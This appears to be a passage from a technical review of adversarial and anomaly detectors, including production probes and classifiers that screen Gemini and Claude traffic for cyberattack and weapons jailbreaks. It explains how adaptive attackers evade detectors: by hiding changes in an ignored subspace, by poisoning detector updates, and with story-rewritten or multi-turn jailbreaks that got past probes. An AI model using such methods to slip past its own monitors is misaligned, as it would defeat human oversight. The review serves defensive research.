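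Carlini and Wagner attribute the result on handwritten digits to the border of MNIST pictures, which is almost always black. As a result, the last 74 of the 784 principal components together contain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the normal variance. Dividing by such a small spread gives any mark on the border an enormous score. The same problem could affect other detectors that score a remainder. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported altered digits more than ten billion standard deviations from the normal average, which suggests that the result reflects the dataset more than the attacks. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between original and altered pictures.

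He and colleagues found that feature squeezing also failed against an adaptive attacker. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, evaded a simplified version of the steganalysis detector almost every time, at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary pictures. They used the simpler features and replaced the original classifier with a neural network, so they did not test the version with 34,671 features. Still, the original argument that the detector was safe because it was not a neural network looks weak, since the features offered little protection.

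### The blind spot of a projected score

Projection has a blind spot that follows directly from its formula. Suppose someone adds a change Vc that lies wholly inside the nuisance subspace, where c lists how far the change extends along each direction. The columns of V are orthonormal, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the remainder is

(x + Vc) − V Vᵀ (x + Vc) = x − V Vᵀ x

The change has cancelled out, so any score computed from the remainder alone is exactly what it was before, whether that score is the remainder's length, its Mahalanobis distance or the output of a neural network. A better score of the remainder or a lower threshold therefore cannot distinguish the changed input from the original.

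The blind spot matters only if changes inside V affect something other than the detector's score. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is positive, and the detector used with it removes the input's first coordinate and takes the length of the remaining vector as its score.

| Input | Features | Classifier's sum | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.54 |
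| Altered along the first axis | (−2, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.8 | 0.54 |

The classifier's answer changes, but the detector's score does not change. The same could happen with prompts if a probe ignores 16 dataset directions, because the language model still uses the whole activation.

Carlini and Wagner's retest of Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector comes close to showing directly that an attacker can hide changes in V. The detector ignored the components with the most variance, which correspond to V here. Images altered only in those components fooled the classifier and went undetected. But the detector ignored most of the space, whereas the inspection method NFAD removes only a small part of it, which leaves an attacker far less room.

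One could try to close the gap by making the classifier ignore the same directions as the detector. Changes inside V would then affect neither, but an attacker could still use the remaining directions. Carlini and Wagner tested a related defence, a classifier restricted to the leading components of a picture. Keeping only 25 of the 784 components made one simple network nearly three times as hard to fool, but it was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Restricting a convolutional network in the same way brought no benefit.

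### What limits its use

An attacker can change the features only by changing the picture's pixels, and there may be no pixel change that moves the features in the desired direction while staying exactly inside V. NFAD makes such a change harder to find by using a separate subspace at each of four layers. However, the attacker can move the features slightly outside V without being detected, as long as the score stays below the threshold.

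An attacker who alters a physical object faces a further constraint, because the change must still work when photographed. He et al. cite evidence that adversarial pictures can meet this constraint, and people who spoof face recognition already choose their own screens and lighting. Physical limits may also protect V less than the rest of the space, because anyone in front of the camera can change the lighting.

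Keeping V secret may not protect the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested whether secrecy protected other detectors, using an attacker who knew the method but lacked the trained detector and its exact training data. Against one detector, the attacker succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. An attacker with 5% of the training data defeated another detector. V may be especially easy to guess because a good estimate is stable. If the nuisance is strong, two people who photograph similar products and use the same public network should arrive at similar subspaces.

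Of the defences tested, one that used fresh randomness for every input held up best. On CIFAR-10, an attacker had to make changes about five times larger to deceive it, but a person still could not see them.

A second detector could score the length of Vᵀx, the part that the first one removes. This would limit the size of a hidden change but not prevent it. If ordinary lamps move the features by up to 3 units and the alarm is set at 4, an attacker can still move them by almost 4. The second detector would also bring back some of the false alarms that the projection was meant to prevent, because an honest user with an unusual lamp may exceed 4 units. A high second score might work better as a reason to request another photograph than as a reason to reject the input.

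Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped that several imperfect detectors together would be hard to evade. When He and colleagues combined three independent detectors, an adaptive attacker needed changes hardly larger than those that defeated the strongest of the three. This result is discouraging but not decisive, because the three were not designed to catch what the others missed, whereas a monitor on V would be. There seems to be no published test of such a monitor, or of a secret V, against an adaptive attacker.

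### Why strong claims about detection deserve suspicion

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that letting a model reject altered pictures, instead of requiring it to classify them correctly, at most doubles the size of the change it can withstand.

Call a classifier with a detector robust at distance e for a picture if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance e, either gives the right label or rejects it. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance e/2:

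1. Run the system on the altered picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within distance e/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

For example, let e be 8, and let the altered picture lie 4 units from the original. A search for a picture that the system accepts within 4 units of the altered one must succeed, because the original is such a picture. Any picture the search finds is at most 8 units from the original. The system is robust at that distance, so it labels the accepted picture correctly. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

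Conversely, a classifier robust at e/2 yields a detector robust at e, though the detector may reject more unaltered pictures. Both constructions are impractical because they require searching every picture within a given distance. But they need no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, not of computing power, limits robust classifiers. A classifier with record robustness would therefore be surprising even if it were inefficient.

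Readers can use this to check a published claim. Tramèr converted the results of 14 detectors into the accuracy they implied for a classifier at half the distance, and compared that with the best robust classifiers of the time. The implied accuracy was far higher for 12 of the 14. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results implied an accuracy of at least 76%, while the best real classifier reached 30%. For feature squeezing, the figures were 67% and 54%. None of the papers had claimed a breakthrough in classification, and most had tested only fixed attacks.

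The comparison looks very different for defences with a mathematical guarantee. A guaranteed classifier achieved a robust accuracy of 39%, and a guaranteed detector achieved 37% at twice the distance. When both distances were doubled, the classifier achieved 33% and the detector 32%.

A projected score is a special case. If the detector accepts a normal input, it also accepts every version whose features differ only inside V. For the whole system to be robust at distance e in feature space, the classifier must therefore label all such versions within that distance correctly on its own, so even the factor of two is lost along these directions.

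The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't obey it, so the theorem doesn't apply to stickers. The theorem is also about altered copies of inputs that have a correct label, so it doesn't directly apply to a broken part or a printed face.

### Recent tests with informed attackers

Newer detectors show the same pattern. *TriScore* (2026) combines three scores for out-of-distribution detection and includes a test against an attacker who takes the detector into account. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier got wrong and the detector missed, at a threshold that flags 5% of normal pictures.

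| Network | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T looked by far the safest in the first test but was the worst in the second, so a static test isn't reliable even for ranking the options. The same altered pictures also evaded several standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although nobody had designed them to do so. According to the paper, *TriScore* is not robust to this attack.

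Training on altered pictures makes a detector harder to deceive but less accurate when there is no attack. *RODEO* (2025) describes a detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.1% to zero under attack, which means that every abnormal picture scored below every normal one. After training on altered pictures, it scored 87.4% without an attack and 70.2% with one. On the industrial photographs of MVTec AD, a detector trained this way scored only 61.5% without an attack and 14.9% with one. Ordinary inspection detectors exceed 98% there without an attack, so few factories would accept such a loss of accuracy. *HALO* (2025) adds that making the classifier robust is not enough, and uses a two-dimensional example to argue that training must include altered versions of both normal and abnormal inputs.

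### Attackers and changed conditions together

Few studies test a detector against both adaptive attackers and harmless changes to inputs. A detector needs both tests because it can do well on the first by flagging everything unusual and on the second by flagging almost nothing.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector fitted only to normal pictures. On the idea that an attack's effect grows suddenly at one or two layers, part of the detector predicts a network's earlier features from its final ones and scores the prediction error. Yun and colleagues compared pictures with altered copies and found growth beyond the normal range in 87.5% of attacked copies and 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. In use, the detector has no original for comparison and must rely on the prediction error.

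*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of inputs instead of a single one. It compares the batch with a set of known clean images by how widely the features spread and how they respond to a little random noise. The table gives the share of attacked batches it detected at a false alarm rate of about 5%. The adaptive attacker in each row tried to evade the statistic named there.

| Statistic | 10 pictures, static attack | 10 pictures, adaptive attack | 50 pictures, adaptive attack |
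|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

Combining two measures helped a great deal here, unlike in the experiment by He and colleagues. Against a different adaptive attack, however, the combined method detected only 44.8% of batches of 50, hardly more than the 41.5% detected by measuring the response to noise alone. A detector that judges pictures one at a time caught none.

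Every picture in these test batches was altered, but few real attackers would send such a batch. In another test, which used a static attack, the method detected 96.1% of batches of 1,000 pictures when one in 10 was altered, 39.6% when one in 20 was, and 11.1% when one in 50 was. It is therefore unlikely to catch an attacker who needs to get only one altered picture through.

Zhou and colleagues tested harmless change with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten classes. The two statistics flagged 9.8% and 7.8% of these batches, instead of the intended 5%. With thresholds raised to flag only 1% of these batches, the statistics still detected more than 99% of attacked batches. However, that attack was static, and a higher threshold also makes evasion easier for an adaptive attacker. The shift to CIFAR-10.1 was also mild compared with a failed lamp or a new language.

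Safeguards for language models have the same weakness. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, and sees such tests as a complement to tests on unfamiliar datasets.

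## Thresholds, false alarms and drift in deployed systems

A deployed detector has to judge each input as it arrives, so its operator sets the threshold in advance, usually from normal inputs collected before any change in conditions. A change that raises every score equally, like the dimmer lamp in the first section, leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make that threshold useless.

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and abnormal scores follow the same curve with a mean of 3.6. The AUROC is 99.5%, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of normal inputs and catches 90% of abnormal ones. The detector flags 9% of normal inputs if a new microphone raises every score by 1, and 37% if it raises every score by 2.

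A downward shift in scores is harder to notice than an upward one. If every score drops by 1, false alarms almost disappear, which looks like an improvement, but the detector catches only 61% of abnormal inputs.

### When attacks are rare

Even without distribution shift, a false alarm rate of 1% may be far too high. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. Among a million inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks but also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, or about 10,000. Only about 0.9% of the flagged inputs are attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless input in 11,000.

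With the microphone that raises every score by 1, the detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags more than 92,000 harmless inputs, so only 0.1% of the inputs it flags are attacks. If the same detector were used in a factory where one product in 100 is defective, nearly half of the products it flagged before any shift would be defective.

A second, more careful check on the flagged inputs can help a lot, because attacks are about 90 times as common there as in the original traffic. If the second check also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs, it leaves 81 attacks and 100 false alarms. This assumes the two checks make independent errors. If both react to the format of an email, for example, they will flag many of the same harmless emails.

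### Rescaling scores in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition engineers try to make one threshold work for every customer and every phone by rescaling each score s:

s' = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of reference scores. In z-norm, the reference scores come from comparing the enrolled customer's model with recordings of other people, which corrects for a model that gives everyone high scores. In t-norm, they come from comparing the test recording with other people's models, which corrects for a recording that scores high against every model, perhaps because of its channel. Engineers can also apply z-norm and then t-norm, which is called zt-norm.

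Suppose a caller scores 1.4 against the claimed customer's model on one phone and 2.0 on another. On the first phone, the call's scores against other models average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. On the second, they average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. After t-norm, both calls score 2.0.

Vesnicer and Mihelič tested all three versions on NIST's 2005 evaluation, with and without nuisance attribute projection (NAP). Each cell shows the equal error rate, followed by NIST's detection cost, in which the false acceptance rate counted about ten times as much as the false rejection rate.

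| Normalization | SVM | SVM with NAP | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio with NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% / 0.031 | 6.7% / 0.025 | 9.9% / 0.044 | 6.4% / 0.031 |
| z-norm | 8.3% / 0.030 | 6.8% / 0.023 | 10.4% / 0.043 | 6.4% / 0.024 |
| t-norm | 7.5% / 0.029 | 6.1% / 0.021 | 11.2% / 0.040 | 6.8% / 0.029 |
| zt-norm | 8.1% / 0.027 | 6.1% / 0.021 | 12.0% / 0.040 | 7.1% / 0.021 |

Normalization lowered the detection cost in all twelve comparisons but raised the equal error rate in eight. It improved results at strict thresholds, which let few impostors through, but often worsened them at looser ones. A detector of rare attacks also needs a strict threshold, so detection cost is probably the better metric for it.

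Normalization still helped once the channel was removed. For the likelihood ratio, zt-norm cut the cost by 9% without NAP and by about a third with it. However, both measures use the threshold that works best on the test itself, so the study does not measure how well a threshold chosen beforehand would have worked.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee on the false alarm rate without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The developer sets aside n normal inputs that played no part in building the detector, scores them, and sorts the scores. To allow a false alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score at position

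⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 normal inputs and an α of 1%, this is the 990th score. A new normal input can exceed it only by ranking among the top ten of the 1,000 scores, old and new. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, every rank is equally likely, so the chance is at most 1%.

Guaranteeing a low false alarm rate requires many normal examples. A guaranteed rate of 0.05% takes at least 1,999, and the 0.009% in the earlier calculation takes more than 11,000. The guarantee also applies only to the average across all inputs. If a tenth of the calls come from mobile phones, an overall rate of 1% could mean no false alarms on landlines and 10% on mobiles.

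The argument depends on the old and new inputs being exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. A failed lamp breaks this assumption by systematically raising the new scores, so the 1% guarantee no longer holds.

Projection can restore the guarantee if the new lamp moves the features only inside the nuisance subspace V, because the remainder then doesn't change and its scores are still exchangeable with the old ones. The developer would have to estimate V from separate data, since fitting V to the set-aside inputs would make their scores unusually low. In practice the removal is incomplete. On engine blades, for instance, Cao and colleagues' projection removed only a small part of the effect of new lighting, so a threshold set under the old lighting would probably still give extra false alarms.

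### One threshold for all machine sounds

Full-spectrum benchmarks and tests that mix lighting conditions penalise a detector whose scores shift between conditions. So does the annual DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) competition, in which teams try to detect faulty machines from short sound recordings. *Handling Domain Shifts for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025), a review of this work, notes that a different type of microphone can change the sound much more than a subtle fault does.

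*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which teams get 990 normal recordings of each machine from a source condition and ten from a target condition. The two conditions may differ in machine speed or load, microphone position, or background noise. Test recordings are not labelled by condition, and teams must use one threshold for both. The final test uses machine types absent from the development data, so teams cannot tune their systems on known faults.

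The organisers compute an AUROC for each condition by comparing that condition's normal recordings with the faulty recordings from both conditions. Suppose normal and faulty recordings score 1 and 2 under the source condition, and 3 and 4 under the target condition. The ranking within each condition is perfect, but the target AUROC is only 50% because normal target recordings score above faulty source recordings.

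The organisers' baseline detector compresses and reconstructs the sound spectrum and uses the reconstruction error as its score. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector's AUROC for a toy car in the 2026 development data fell from 75.6% under the source condition to 37.9% under the target condition. A second version computes two Mahalanobis distances, one with the covariance of each condition, and uses the smaller. It raised the target figure to 53.2%. But on a fan in the 2025 data, the two versions scored 38.8% and 38.6% under the target condition, so the second version does not reliably help.

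In 2025, 35 teams took part. Six beat both baselines under the source condition and 25 under the target condition, but only four did so under both. Among the top 20 teams, those with a higher source AUROC tended to have a lower target AUROC. One would expect this if some of the differences between systems came from shifting the source and target scores relative to each other. For example, lowering all the target scores makes normal target recordings look more normal, but it also makes faulty ones harder to tell from normal source recordings.

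Several of the high-ranking teams used score normalization. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and Ebbers, 2025) describes a version based on how densely the training examples lie around a new recording. With only ten target examples, even a normal target recording may be far from its nearest neighbour. A distance of 2 units is unremarkable in a region where the examples are also about 2 units apart, but suspicious where they are 0.5 apart. The method consistently improved results on several datasets.

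Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the density estimate depends on how many neighbours the detector uses. A neighbourhood that is too large includes points from another cluster. Under the DCASE rules, each target example has only nine others from its own condition, so a neighbourhood of ten must include a source recording. To avoid this, they end the neighbourhood where the distance suddenly jumps.

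### Results and submitted thresholds in 2026

The 2026 edition added a second microphone, placed farther from the machine, which picks up relatively more background noise. *Noise-Aware Reference Denoising for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (Kim, 2026) uses this microphone to estimate the noise and subtract it from the near recording. Because the method measures the noise as it occurs, it needs no collection of past conditions. But the far microphone also picks up some of the machine's sound, and subtracting everything it records could remove evidence of a fault, so Kim estimated only the steady noise floor. Kim's best entry officially scored 60.2, compared with 59.8 and 54.8 for the two baselines and 70.2 for the winner (DCASE, 2026). The score is a harmonic mean of the AUROCs and of AUROCs restricted to low false alarm rates.

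Teams also submitted yes-or-no decisions, which did not count towards the ranking. Many of their thresholds were unusable. Four teams flagged every recording of all five machines, and two of these teams ranked above the baselines. One of those two had an AUROC of 86.9% on a machine listed as a blower and dust collector, so a better threshold on the same scores could have separated many of the anomalous recordings from the normal ones.

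The winner had an AUROC of 88.6% on the same machine. At its threshold, it caught every fault, but only 60.6% of its flags were correct. Half of the 200 test recordings were faulty, so it must have flagged 65 of the 100 normal ones. On a sander, the winner's threshold was much stricter and it caught about 46% of the faults. Teams had no faulty recordings of these machines and only ten normal ones from the target condition, so they had little to base a threshold on. A factory installing a detector on a new machine would have similarly little data.

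### Probes on long prompts at Google DeepMind

Developers of language models face the same problem with far more traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google has since deployed.

Each probe's threshold was chosen on validation data, with a false alarm on an ordinary prompt weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probes were then tested on different kinds of prompt. For example, none of the ordinary prompts in the validation data were about programming, but all of those in the test were. Random cross-validation would hide the effect of such a change, as Fomin found with prompt detectors.

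The shift to longer prompts hurt the probes' performance most. The probes were trained on short prompts, but users also paste in whole code repositories, and the long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of harmless prompts flagged and the share of attacks missed.

| Classifier | Short harmless, flagged | Long harmless, flagged | Short attacks, missed | Long attacks, missed |
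|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

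On long prompts, the first probe can miss attacks because it averages scores across tokens. If 100 malicious tokens sit among 900,000 harmless ones, they carry only about 1/9,000 of the weight in the average. The third probe is prone to false alarms on long prompts because it takes the highest score, and each extra harmless token is another chance to cross the threshold. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing it, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would raise one 59% of the time.

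Kramár and colleagues selected the fourth probe, which takes the attention-weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and then uses the highest average. It does nearly as well on long prompts as the probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train as a probe trained only on short prompts.

Other shifts remained difficult. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless conversations on the subject. It missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the weighted error was lower than with either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

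These rates come from test sets, some built from real user traffic, not from the deployed system. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a probe that flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts and caught 91% of attacks would produce about 77 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Flag rates on Claude's traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from live traffic for a system that protects Anthropic's Claude models from jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model. The final score is a weighted sum of their scores.

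The team ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. An earlier generation had refused 0.38%.

The 0.05% flag rate includes any real attacks the system caught, so the false alarm rate can only be lower. How much lower depends on how common attacks are. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, at most a fifth of the flags would be real attacks.

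Two of the team's earlier systems provide a rare measurement of how a threshold transfers to real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Fewer refusals are convenient for users, but a lower rate may also mean that the system misses more attacks, as in the example where every score dropped by 1. One system's refusal rate was almost twice the other's, so a developer can't correct for the change with one fixed factor.

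The new system also held up well against deliberate attacks. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, which suggests the subject of a request still influenced its score.

Neither company describes projecting out nuisance directions as part of its solution. Kramár and colleagues used varied training data and better ways of combining token scores, and Cunningham and colleagues smoothed the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. Both teams added a second classifier. The lack of projection fits Fomin's results, since a probe trained on labeled attacks can already learn to discount some irrelevant variation. Length is also hard to project out, because much of the damage occurs when the probe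 combines thousands of token scores, after it has read the activations.

### Updating the nuisance directions

Lamps age, suppliers change materials, and users write prompts in new ways, so a subspace estimated once will gradually become outdated. If a developer replaces the network, the old directions may have no meaning in the new feature space, so the developer has to re-estimate V from scratch.

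For gradual changes, the operator can update the covariance matrix from which V comes. If Δ is a newly measured change in the features of normal inputs, the update is

C_new = (1 − ρ) C_old + ρ ΔΔᵀ

and the leading eigenvectors of C_new form the new V. The constant ρ controls how quickly the estimate forgets. With ρ = 0.01, the weight of the old data halves after 69 updates.

A change in the alarm rate can be a sign that the detector needs updating. If a detector receives 10,000 inputs a day and normally flags 1% of them, it should raise about 100 alarms a day, give or take 10 or so. A day with 200 alarms is almost certainly not chance. But a failing lamp, a batch of defective products and a wave of attacks can all raise the count, so someone has to look at the flagged inputs before treating the change as nuisance variation.

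Whether the update is safe depends on where Δ comes from. A factory can photograph the same correct tray every morning and compare its features with those from the first day. The tray has not changed, so any difference must come from the conditions. Comparing the average of recently accepted inputs with the old average is more convenient, but nobody has checked that those inputs are normal.

An attacker could exploit the second approach. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when an input lies more than 3 units from the normal mean, and the attacker supplies a fifth of the inputs, each 2.5 units from the mean in the direction of a planned attack. If we ignore ordinary noise, none of these inputs triggers an alarm, but they move the average of the accepted inputs by 0.5 units.

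Adding the direction of the movement to V is a much riskier response to drift than moving the normal mean. If the operator moves the mean, the attacker gains little, because an input can now lie 3.5 units from the old mean instead of 3. If the operator adds the direction to V, the detector ignores it, and the attacker can go any distance along it. The attacker could also need a smaller share of the traffic, since V depends only on the direction of the change, not its size. Requiring a minimum size for Δ would help, but an attacker could try to reach it over several updates.

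Updating a detector on the products it accepts can go wrong even without an attacker. If a worn tool leaves scratches that grow slightly longer each week, the detector may learn to treat them as nuisance variation.

One safeguard is to measure, before each update, how much of the evidence from a fixed collection of known defects or attacks would fall inside the new V. A sudden increase would be a reason to reject the update, although the collection can't represent a new kind of attack. The operator could also keep the original detector running and have someone inspect a sample of the inputs that it flags but the updated detector accepts. Some will be harmless inputs under new conditions, which the update was meant to let through, but a slowly introduced attack should also be among them because the original detector has not adapted to it.

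Every accepted update also requires a new threshold. Removing another direction shortens the remainders of both normal and abnormal inputs, so the old threshold would miss more anomalies. The normal inputs used to reset it need the same checks as those used to update V, because undetected attacks among them would raise the threshold.
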